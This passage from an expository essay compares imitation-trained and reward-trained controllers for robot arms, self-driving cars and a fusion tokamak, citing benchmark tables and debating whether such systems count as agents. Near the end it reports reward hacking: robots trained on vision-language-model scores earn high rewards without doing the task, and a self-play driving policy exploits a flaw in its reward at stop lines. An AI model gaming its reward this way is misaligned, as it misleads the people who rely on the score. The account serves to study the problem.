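| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

On the last task, switching from cloning to CQL raised success by 9 percentage points, and switching to the noisy log raised it by another 62. So reward helped most when the log contained failures, because the learner could use it to distinguish them from successes, whereas cloning would have imitated both.

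The gains on expert data also depended on careful tuning, which the researchers did without further trials on the tasks. Before tuning, CQL did worse than cloning on two of the three tasks. Cloning still did better on a door-opening task with human demonstrations, at 86.3 per cent against 79.1.

Abe and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a single network to control 16 simulated walking robots, using pooled data from all of them. Nine of the robots had four legs, six had two and one had six. The expert logs came from fully trained policies, and the replay logs covered the whole course of those policies' training. In each suboptimal log, 70 per cent of the data came from early in training, when the policies were still clumsy.

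| Log | Average reward, cloning | Average reward, IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, forwards | 63.31 | 63.39 |
| Expert, backwards | 67.17 | 67.10 |
| Replay, forwards | 49.71 | 54.61 |
| Replay, backwards | 42.87 | 51.86 |
| 70% suboptimal, forwards | 30.52 | 36.62 |
| 70% suboptimal, backwards | 41.42 | 38.69 |
| Mean of all six | 49.17 | 52.05 |

The methods tie on expert data. On the four mixed logs, IQL averages 45.4 and cloning 41.1, although cloning wins on one of them.

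Pooling the robots' data also lowered some scores. On the suboptimal forward log, IQL scored 54 for one humanoid when trained on that robot's data alone and 6 when trained on data from all the robots, while a four-legged robot improved from 14 to 52. Abe and colleagues attribute the drops to different robots' data producing conflicting updates to the shared network, and they reduced the drops by updating the network for one group of similar bodies at a time.

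None of these methods escapes the limit that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for learning without interaction.

### Asking for a return

A decision transformer uses rewards without estimating the value of any action. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Decision Transformer*. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it reads a sequence of the form

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

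where Rₜ is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the run. If a run earned rewards of 1, 0 and 3, its returns-to-go were 4, 3 and 3.

The network learns to predict each recorded action from the return-to-go, the state and the preceding steps, with the same penalty for errors as in cloning. In effect, it learns what controllers in the log did in a given state when they went on to earn a given amount of reward.

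To use a decision transformer, a person requests a return, such as 4. The network predicts an action that would go with that return, the robot carries it out, and the program lowers the requested return by the reward received. After a reward of 1, the network predicts an action to go with a return of 3. The person has to choose the initial request, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this can add a lot of tuning if nobody knows the right value.

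Chen and colleagues tested the method on nine logs of simulated walking and hopping robots, with scores scaled so that an expert gets 100. The decision transformer averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for cloning. Moving all the reward to the end of each run cut CQL's score on one hopping log from 111.0 to 9.0 but hardly changed the decision transformer's. Value learning has to pass a late reward back through every earlier step, but a return-to-go already includes it at the start. *Tiny Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion using Decision Transformers* (2024) applies the method to four-legged robots.

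The decision transformer doesn't need the restraints that value learning needs. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because it never searches for the action with the highest learned value, a search that tends to select actions whose values are overestimated.

But it also loses the main benefit of learning values, because it doesn't stitch reliably. On the small map, the run from A through B has a return of 0, and the best recorded return from A is 2. Requesting a return of 2 at A produces the move to E. No run from A earned 10, so the model has no example to follow when asked for 10. Chen and colleagues did find shortest paths on a graph after training only on random walks, by requesting the highest likely return at each point. That works if some walk from each point happened to take a good route, which is likely with many random walks but not with three runs.

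### Mistaking luck for skill

Requesting a high return can also lead the controller to imitate lucky gambles. Suppose option A returns 10 or 0 with equal chance, and option B always returns 6. In the log, every run that returned 10 used A, so a decision transformer asked for 10 picks A and averages 5. A value learner estimates the average return of each option, 5 for A and 6 for B, and picks B.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) identified this problem in *You Can't Count on Luck* and showed that more data doesn't remove it. In one of their examples, a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Of the runs that earned 1 with either action, a third had gambled. A model that perfectly copies those runs also gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

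They also proved that, given unlimited data, the model reliably delivers the requested outcome if and only if knowing that outcome wouldn't change anyone's predictions of how the world responds to each action. A return of 10 fails this condition, because A has a one-half chance of paying out, but learning that a run returned 10 makes it certain that A paid out. Ortega and colleagues similarly argue that choosing which return to request is an action, but the model treats the request as evidence about hidden facts, in this case that the gamble will pay out.

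Asking for 6 would produce B, but whoever asked would already need to know that 6 was the best reliable result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that this kind of training finds the best policy only under stricter conditions than value learning needs, including that the world is nearly predictable.

Standard robot simulations are nearly predictable, so the problem doesn't show up in them. Paster and colleagues give driving as an example of a less predictable task. The fastest trips in a driving log may include some where the driver overtook on a blind bend and no car happened to be coming.

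### Repairs and rivals

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, fixes this by replacing each run's return with the average for a cluster of runs, which luck can't inflate. One network sorts the recorded runs into clusters, and a second uses the clusters to help predict how the world will change next. Training penalises the first network when its clusters make that prediction easier and rewards it when they help predict the controller's actions, so the clusters tend to group runs by what the controller did. In the example, runs that chose A would all get the label 5 and runs that chose B the label 6, so asking for the highest label produces B.

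In a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81 per cent of games, compared with 70 per cent for CQL and 57 per cent for an ordinary decision transformer. Training the ordinary decision transformer on all 5 million logged steps instead of 5 per cent of them did not improve its performance.

*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) complicates this by reporting a score of 0.93 out of 1 for an ordinary decision transformer on the same log. This version always takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability, which may explain part of the difference. That rule would solve Paster and colleagues' gamble, where the safe action has a probability of two thirds, but it wouldn't help with options A and B, because every run that returned 10 used A.

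Wang and colleagues also list fixes by other groups. QDT addresses stitching by relabeling the recorded runs with learned values. On the small map, this could raise the label for moving from A to B from 0 to 10. ACT replaces the return with the action's advantage over the usual action, and some cloned robot policies now receive a similar label for improvement.

Wang and colleagues make a simpler change. They give the network only the latest return-to-go, because earlier ones differ from it only by rewards already received. The scores they report on nine logs of simulated walking and hopping average 75.0 for the original decision transformer, 77.0 for IQL, 82.6 for their version and 84.1 for a version guided by a learned value function. The method is therefore still competitive in nearly predictable settings, though the highest-scoring version uses the value learning that the original avoided.

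*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) compares the decision transformer with filtered cloning, which keeps only the successful runs, or the top 10 per cent where rewards varied, and trains a small, ordinary network to imitate them. With reward only at the end of each run, filtered cloning averaged a score of 78.22 on nine walking and hopping datasets, against 75.39 for the decision transformer. On two robot-arm tasks, the success rates were 89 per cent for filtered cloning and 86 per cent for the decision transformer. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but filtered cloning used half as many parameters and trained about three times faster.

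Omori and colleagues argue that when reward comes only at the end, the return-to-go mostly just marks which runs were good. Chen and colleagues had already compared the decision transformer with cloning the best tenth of the data. Cloning did about as well on robot tasks, but much worse on Atari games with little data. They think the decision transformer can learn useful things from poor runs too. One of Omori and colleagues' results supports this: training a decision transformer on only the best walking and hopping runs lowered its average to 72.90.

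### Pursuing outcomes or imitating selectively

A decision transformer arguably pursues outcomes. The same parameters produce different behaviour when someone requests a different return, much as V-JEPA 2-AC behaves differently when given a different photograph. Chen and colleagues found that the returns it achieved closely followed the returns they requested, and in one Atari game it exceeded the best score in the log. *OnDeFog* (2026) defines the request at each step as the target minus the rewards received so far. This difference is the remaining distance from a goal, the signal that Rosenblueth and colleagues thought purposeful behaviour depends on.

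The case for selective imitation is that the training only sorts examples by how they turned out. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses this kind of sorting. By Bayes' rule, copying only the successful runs changes the probability of each action to

π(a|s) · P(success | s, a) / P(success | s).

Suppose the controllers in the log chose each of two actions half the time, and one action succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. The copy chooses the better action two thirds of the time, which raises success from 60 to 67 per cent. A controller that pursued success would always choose the better action and reach 80 per cent. If the actions succeeded 51 and 49 per cent of the time, the copy would choose the better one only 51 per cent of the time. The paper calls this a conservative improvement and attributes failures like the one with options A and B to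 a mismatch between what counts as success and what people want on average.

An ordinary decision transformer is better described as selective imitation. It repeats the actions that accompanied a result in the log, whether or not they were a good way to get that result. It probably doesn't meet Butlin's definition of an agent, because each training example supplies the correct action.

Offline value learning has a stronger claim to agency. On the small map, it chooses B because of where B can lead, even though the only recorded run from A through B earned nothing. Its training promotes reward over whole episodes, as Butlin requires. He also requires information about how the system's own outputs affect its later inputs, whereas the log describes another controller's outputs. If the two robots have the same body, that seems close enough. By the standard in *AIXIjs*, however, no offline learner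 is an agent, because its actions never influence its training data.

IQL falls between these cases because it ranks actions by their consequences but learns its final policy by cloning actions from the log. In a predictable world with a log that covers every good route, all these methods could choose the same actions. Offering the controller a choice between a gamble and a certain reward larger than the gamble's average would help to tell them apart.

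## Reward with interaction: behaviour that no one demonstrated

Unlike an offline learner, a learner that practises can try new actions, and it sometimes finds a way of doing a task that isn't in any of its demonstrations. These discoveries look like strong evidence that reward produces agents, because copying can't easily explain them.

### Pushing the can

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained a variant of the cloned robot model OpenVLA on reward. In one simulated task, a two-armed robot had to put a can beside a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it and set it down, and the cloned policy learned to do the same. After reward training, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push objects in other tasks that required placing one beside another.

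The reward was 1 if an attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The policy made eight attempts from each starting scene, choosing its actions partly at random. Training then gave every action in an attempt the weight

(R − mean) / standard deviation,

where R is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards. If two attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so actions in the successful attempts get a weight of about 1.7 and actions in the others about −0.6. Pushing and grasping earn the same if the can ends up beside the pot. A reward with a bonus for picking up the can would have favoured grasping.

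Li and colleagues also made the policy's choices more random than usual during practice and left out a common penalty for departing from the cloned policy.

| Test | Success after cloning | Success after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the can to the pot | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| Placing one object to the right of another | 28.7% | 37.5% |
| Average of 12 two-armed tasks | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| LIBERO, 1 demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
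| LIBERO, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| Average of 4 tasks on real arms | 17.5% | 38.5% |

Reward training with one demonstration per LIBERO task did better than cloning with 50. Reward training for the real arms took place only in simulation, and the examples of pushing also come from simulation.

Reward training did not help when the starting policy never succeeded. When the model had no demonstrations of five of the two-armed tasks, it scored 0 on all five before and after reward training. With 100 demonstrations per task, reward training raised average success from 7.3 to 25.4 per cent, and with 1,000, from 28.2 to 50.4 per cent.

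This is because the formula for the weights compares each attempt with the group's average. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than average, so the algorithm discards the group. On a task that involved picking up two bottles, the policy cloned from 100 demonstrations succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time. If every attempt had that chance, only about 9 per cent of groups would contain a success. Reward training raised this policy's success rate to only 4.3 per cent. The policy cloned from 1,000 demonstrations started at 29.7 per cent, a rate at which 94 per cent of groups would contain a success, and it reached 68.3 per cent after reward training.

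A cloned model can also help a separate policy find its first successes. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) had a cloned model occasionally suggest movements early in training. They penalised the learner for moving in a different direction from the one suggested, but not for moving a different distance, and stopped the suggestions once the learner's rewards were rising steadily. In several simulated tasks, this more than halved the practice the learner needed.

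Other robot arms have learned shorter routes through reward training. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, trained the cloned model Octo on ten simulated tasks. When closing a drawer, the policy cloned from ten demonstrations first found the handle, while the reward-trained policy went straight to closing it. Their quickest runs took about 78 and 18 steps, respectively.

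This method also relied on cloning. Whenever the policy succeeded at least as quickly as the slowest demonstration, the program added that run to the demonstrations and trained the policy to copy it. Success averaged 93 per cent across the ten tasks, compared with 70 per cent for cloning alone and 24 per cent for reward training without the copying. On a pushing task, reward training with only the original ten demonstrations improved the policy only slightly. The policy therefore learned much of its new behaviour by copying its own successful runs.

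### The same task in changed scenes

A new way of moving a can might work only in the scenes where the robot practised. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared cloning with reward training on a simulated pick-and-place task, using OpenVLA for both. The cloned policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program, beyond which more no longer helped. The other policy started with 140 demonstrations and then practised, earning a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. It was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

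| Test conditions | Cloned | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Strong image noise | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| New starting pose for the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |

The new table surface reduced both policies' success by about a tenth of its original level. Moving the object reduced the cloned policy's success by almost two thirds and the reward-trained policy's by a fifth. Cloned policies often continued towards the wrong place, while reward-trained ones recovered from missed grasps.

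*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the comparison with a better cloned policy, which still did clearly worse than the reward-trained one in both familiar and changed scenes. In *FluxVLA Engine*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that PPO raised another cloned model's success rate in familiar scenes from 66.2 to 76.2 per cent on one set of tasks and from 45.9 to 61.3 per cent on another.

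Liu and colleagues attribute the largest gains to the wider range of positions and arm angles that the policy encountered during practice. DAgger would also provide that range, so only a comparison with DAgger could show how much of the gain came from reward.

### Rare scenes on the road

An older driving experiment includes a comparison of this kind. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded by Waymo's cars in San Francisco. They trained a policy to maximise

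E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] + λE[log π(a|s)],

where the first average is over the policy's own simulated driving and the second is over the recordings. The number λ sets how much imitation counts. In situations that the recordings don't cover, the policy has to rely mainly on reward.

The reward covered only safety. The car lost points for coming within 1 metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. Each penalty was one point per metre short of that distance, so a car 0.4 metres from a van and 0.5 metres inside the edge would get −0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1. The car learned everything else, such as keeping to a lane and making progress, by imitation.

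The researchers used a trained classifier to rank scenes by how likely a driving program was to crash or nearly crash in them. They compared four methods, all trained on the hardest tenth of scenes. The closed-loop imitation method resembled GAIL, so its policy was trained in the simulator, without the safety reward.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the recorded driver |
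|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, practice without the safety reward reduced failures (collisions or leaving the road) by 1.6 percentage points compared with cloning, and the combined method reduced them by another 1.6 points. The training algorithms differ in other ways, so these figures only roughly separate the effect of practice from that of the reward. Across all scenes, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined method. The combined method also covered less distance, which may account for some of its safety.

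The other vehicles in the simulator replayed their recorded movements regardless of what the car did. Of 40 sampled failures of the combined method, 15 happened because the car had departed from the recording and a replayed vehicle ran into it.

### Learning from simulated traffic

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy without human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a shared map. One network with 6 million parameters controls all of them and learns from all their experience. The reward encourages reaching a destination and staying in lane, and penalises collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. Each road user gets different weights for these terms and can't see anyone else's, so the policy has to cope with both cautious and reckless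 drivers.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. In a test where several lanes narrowed to one, policies trained for 100 million simulated steps (a step is one move by one road user) crashed, those trained for 10 billion sometimes merged, and those trained for 100 billion always merged safely. The final policy made three-point turns and let other vehicles merge, although it had never received an example of either.

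The same policy beat specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. On one, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged five of those collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In simulated traffic made up of its own copies, with settings that favoured safety, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but they share the road with drivers who behave differently from them.

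Later researchers have found it hard to match these results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies intended for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The policies learned to turn from the correct lane, but they ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other cars giving way. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that longer training alone did not prepare a policy for traffic that behaves differently from copies of itself, and credits Gigaflow's varied rewards with overcoming this problem.

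Adding a little imitation to reward training can help. According to *SPACeR* (2025), drivers trained only on reward may behave unpredictably around people, so its method adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that adding 30 minutes of human driving data to training on 100 maps reduced at-fault collisions from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent in one kind of simulated traffic. Training on 1,000 maps without human data reduced them to 5.8 per cent, so a greater variety of maps helped more than the demonstrations did.

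Driving companies now combine these approaches. Waymo (2026) explained in August that other vehicles in its simulator react when its car brakes or swerves, which makes reinforcement learning possible. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes feedback for reinforcement learning during training and a separate safety check while the car drives. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a model that generates realistic camera and laser-sensor data, and said its system had driven billions of miles in virtual worlds.

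*CLEAR* (2026) uses reward to train a second policy that corrects the path and speed a cloned driving model proposes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a form of DAgger to train camera-based drivers in simulated traffic, because reward training directly on images takes much more practice.

*AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving challenge, limits what reward training can change. Its planner chooses among 8,192 paths taken from recorded driving. Reward training adjusts these choices, with a penalty for departing too far from the cloned planner's preferences. The car can't make a tight U-turn, however much reward it would earn, because none of the paths includes one.

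### Shaping a plasma

In a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine, magnetic coils keep the extremely hot plasma from touching the walls. Nobody can demonstrate this by hand, because the coils need new commands thousands of times a second. Engineers usually design separate feedback controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these with a single network for the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. They specified the plasma's desired current and points its edge should pass through. The reward scored the plasma from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched each target, then combined the scores into one number. An attempt ended early, with a penalty, if the plasma or the coils went outside their operating limits.

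All training took place in a physics simulator, where uncertain properties of the plasma varied between attempts. On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the trained network, whose parameters stayed fixed. The network read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes, and in one experiment it held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for 200 milliseconds.

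Training used a second, larger network, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic could be slow because it never had to run on the tokamak. The policy had to be small and fast, so it kept only the responses that training had produced.

Much the same team later improved the method in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023). They reported shapes up to 65 per cent more accurate in simulation and training at least three times faster, and confirmed the improvements on TCV. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) rewarded a policy for high plasma pressure as long as a learned model predicted a low risk of a disruptive instability. They trained the policy inside that model, which they had trained on records of past experiments, and then ran it on the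 DIII-D tokamak in the United States.

### What novelty is evidence of

The new behaviour in these experiments shows that training did more than copy demonstrations. The best explanation for the robot's pushing the can is that pushing got it to the pot during practice. Cloning could have copied the push only if a person or another system had discovered it first.

That explanation concerns training, however, and may imply little about the finished controller, as the heat pump shows. Suppose a cautious demonstrator had used the rule u = −0.25x. A program that tried other coefficients and kept the one with the lowest total penalty would settle on the earlier rule, u = −0.5x. Nobody demonstrated that rule, and it has a lower penalty than the demonstrator's, but it still fails in the miswired house.

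The pushing robot could be a more complicated case of the same thing. A cloned policy that fumbles a grasp may occasionally knock the can into place. Reward training makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and after many rounds the policy pushes the can regularly. The final policy might contain only a link between a certain kind of scene and a pushing movement. Reward training fails when no attempt succeeds, which fits this account, since there are then no successful actions to make more likely.

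Even the recoveries in Liu and colleagues' experiment don't require more than this. Their policy received only the latest image and the instruction, with no memory of earlier images, so it couldn't distinguish an object that had just moved from one that had been there all along. If it had practised reaching for objects from many positions, it could already respond correctly.

This explanation is harder to apply to Gigaflow. When the researchers blocked a road 156 metres ahead of a car, it took another route. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe this as long-horizon planning, although the policy has no search component and chooses each action in a single pass through the network. The policy might represent where each route leads, or it might have met so many blocked roads in 1.6 billion kilometres of driving that it learned a suitable turn for each arrangement. The critic's estimates fell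 when the obstacle appeared, so the critic had learned that the obstacle mattered. But a separate network chooses the actions, so the fall doesn't show how the policy chose the new route.

The car's use of its own size raises a similar doubt. In the same situation, a narrow vehicle squeezes past an obstacle, a compact one makes a U-turn and a large one makes a three-point turn. The policy receives the vehicle's dimensions as an input and was trained with many sizes, so these differences may not show adaptation. A more demanding test would change the steering without indicating the change in the policy's inputs.

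To test the robot arm, researchers could fix a low strip to the table between the can and the pot, so that pushing tips the can over. If no strip appeared in training, a policy that simply repeated the push would probably fail, while one that predicted the result might lift the can over the strip at the first attempt. One trial wouldn't be enough to tell them apart, because a policy might return to grasping just because the scene looked unfamiliar, and a planner might push because it had never learned what a strip does. The researchers would also need to vary the obstacle and examine what the network represents before the arm moves.

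Controllers trained without reward can also do things nobody demonstrated. An imitation-trained controller that drifts off course does many such things, though few are useful. V-JEPA 2-AC, which wasn't trained on reward, finds useful movements by searching while the arm is in use. In the pushing robot, the search we know about took place during training.

The pushing robot is an agent by Butlin's definition, whether or not its finished policy searches. It would be one even if practice had only improved its grasping. AXE's planner would probably qualify for the same reason, although it can only follow paths that came from recorded driving.

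## Controllers cloned first and then trained on reward

Many engineers now train a robot model by imitation and then on reward, as Li and colleagues did with the pushing robot. The resulting controller is hard to classify as imitation-trained or reward-trained. People who attribute agency to reward have to say how much reward training it takes, while those who think a cloned controller can be an agent have to explain what the reward adds.

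### Reweighting what the clone already does

Reward training that starts from a clone often includes a penalty for departing from it. Write π₀ for the cloned policy, π for the new one and r(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory τ. Training then maximises

E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two policies behave identically and grows as they move apart. If the policy can shift probability freely from one trajectory to another, the best solution is

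π*(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β).

Each trajectory's new probability is its probability under the clone multiplied by a factor that rises with its reward. When β is large, this factor is close to 1 for every trajectory, so the clone hardly changes. As β approaches 0, all the probability shifts to the trajectories with the highest reward. In practice, some outcomes depend on chance, and in those cases the formula is only an approximation.

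Suppose a clone is meant to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It succeeds in 17 per cent of runs, opens the wrong drawer in 14 per cent and fails in some other way in 69 per cent. A program that monitors the runs scores these outcomes 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20. Dividing each score by β = 0.2 and taking the exponential gives factors of e³ = 20.1, e^2.75 = 15.6 and e¹ = 2.7. Multiplying the clone's percentages by these factors and rescaling them to total 100 gives new percentages of 46, 29 and 25.

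| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| β = 0.5 | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| β = 0.2 | 46% | 29% | 25% |
| β = 0.05 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| β = 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

At β = 0.2, the wrong drawer has become twice as common, although it scores 0.55 and success scores 0.60. A little reward training makes an outcome more common if it scores above the average of all the clone's runs, which here is 0.32. Only much stronger training clearly favors success over the wrong drawer. If the program had scored the wrong drawer 0.60 and the right one 0.55, strong training would have almost eliminated success.

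The controllers in the table range from a clone to something close to a pure maximiser, with no natural cutoff between them. Butlin's definition depends on whether the learning process responds to how actions affect later rewards, which it does here at any finite β. A controller trained with a very large β would therefore qualify as an agent, even though it would behave almost exactly like the clone. Butlin, who thinks agency develops gradually during training, could reply that this controller has barely begun to develop it.

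The clone also limits what reward can do. In the formula, reward multiplies the clone's probabilities, so an action with a probability of zero stays at zero. If a demonstrator takes a certain action on one visit in ten, there is a 59 per cent chance that it will be absent from five recorded visits, and a clone that copies the recorded frequencies will then never try it. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, proved that in some tasks with too few demonstrations, this happens at least half the time, and no policy limited to the clone's actions can then match the demonstrator. They instead trained the first policy to vary its actions more where demonstrations were scarce, which improved later reward training without making the first policy perform worse. In practice, reward training can also produce movements that the clone never made, because it adjusts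 the network's parameters.

### Reading values out of a clone

The same relation between probability and reward can run backwards. If demonstrators choose better actions more often, the probabilities in a clone contain information about how good each action is. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, assume that an action's probability is proportional to e^(Q/α), which gives

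Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log π₀(a|s) + αH(s).

V(s) is the average return the clone gets from state s, and the entropy H(s) measures how spread out its choices are. Suppose V is 5, α is 1, and the clone chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The two actions' values are then about 5.3 and 3.9, which average to 5 when weighted by those probabilities.

The clone supplies only the differences in value between actions, so the researchers estimated V, the value of each state, by running the clone and recording its rewards. A second policy then started from these values and learned from reward. At each step, the robot took whichever policy's suggested action had the higher estimated value. On real tasks such as pipe assembly, one to two hours of practice raised the success rate to as much as 3.75 times the clone's.

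A demonstrator may also prefer an action out of habit, in which case the action's probability is a poor guide to its value. Still, the result suggests that a network trained without reward can hold information it would otherwise have to learn from reward. It doesn't show that the clone uses this information to compare outcomes, because the researchers did that calculation outside the clone.

### Practice labelled as better or worse

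The robotics company Physical Intelligence has combined the two methods more closely. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) describes a robot model that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes. The model learns first from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many robots, then improves at each task in rounds.

1. The robot attempts the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
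2. A second network learns from all the data so far to predict how many more steps the robot needs. The reward is −1 per step, with a large penalty if the attempt fails.
3. For each recorded action, the algorithm compares what followed with that prediction. It labels the action positive if the result beats a threshold and negative otherwise. Expert corrections always count as positive.
4. The policy learns to predict all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input.

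When the robot is working, the program always sets the label to positive. Suppose the second network predicts 200 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 130. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, an advantage of +20. If the later prediction were 160, the advantage would be −10. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's own attempts counted as positive.

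The fourth step has the form of imitation, since the policy learns to predict the action in every example, with essentially the same penalty for errors as in cloning. But reward determines the labels, and the label changes what the robot does. A fumbled grasp stays in the data with a negative label, and the robot later receives a positive label as a request for a better-than-usual action. A decision transformer works similarly, but the request is for a total return.

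Adding the robot's own attempts more than doubled successful completions per hour for varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts on every task except varied laundry. It made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without expert corrections raised completions per hour by 50 per cent.

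The researchers also tried to remove one particular fault, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid the shirt out in a way that often led the earlier policy to make this mistake, and counted only folds with the collar up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

Training on labelled failures seems to have mattered. On the same data, a method that clones each action with a weight based on its advantage, much as IQL does, produced a controller with a reasonable success rate that worked much more slowly. Amin and colleagues point out that such methods largely discard the poor examples. A version of PPO also performed much worse.

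The label's effect can be made stronger than it was in training. Suppose the policy chooses a quick movement 20 per cent of the time without a label and 60 per cent of the time with a positive one. The label triples the quick movement's probability and halves that of the alternatives. Applying both factors twice to the unlabelled probabilities and rescaling raises the quick movement to 90 per cent. Amin and colleagues found that strengthening the label too much could make the robot's motions overly aggressive, so they did so only moderately.

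By Butlin's definition, the fourth step alone wouldn't make the robot an agent, but the whole procedure probably would. The second network learns how actions affect the rest of an attempt, and its outputs affect the policy through the labels. The procedure also uses the robot's own attempts, which the offline methods could not use.

Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.7, is even harder to classify. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it trains on recordings with notes about their quality and speed, so failed and slow attempts remain useful. The company reports that this single model matches the reward-trained specialists on laundry, espresso and box tasks. A note that an attempt went badly carries some of the same information as a low reward.

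### Rewards that a robot can earn without doing the task

People judged the outcomes in Amin and colleagues' experiments. This takes a lot of work, so many researchers instead use a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text, to score video of the robot. These models make mistakes that a person would easily notice. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a model that gave full marks to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have put the toy. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

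Scores can also depend on how the instruction is worded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, had models score recordings of real robots under several phrasings of the same instruction. When the rewording turned a description of an action into a description of its goal, or the reverse, some general-purpose models judged more than half of the recordings a success under one phrasing and a failure under another. Two models trained specifically to score robots did this for 9 and 11 per cent of the recordings.

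Reward training can turn such mistakes into behaviour. In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), robots started with random movements and were trained only on a model's scores. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro gave the scores, the robots often earned high ones without doing the task. Some of the models' errors came from giving partial credit when an object was merely close to its goal. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot trained to assemble a nut collected high predicted rewards throughout training but never succeeded.

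*Robometer* (2026) describes a robot whose task was to put corn in a pot. During practice, the scoring model RoboReward correctly labelled 6 successes and wrongly reported 45 more. The trained policy often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack.

Engineers call this reward hacking. In cases like these, they can easily detect it by checking whether the robot does the task. A more recent experiment found a form of reward hacking that this check misses.

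### The wrong drawer

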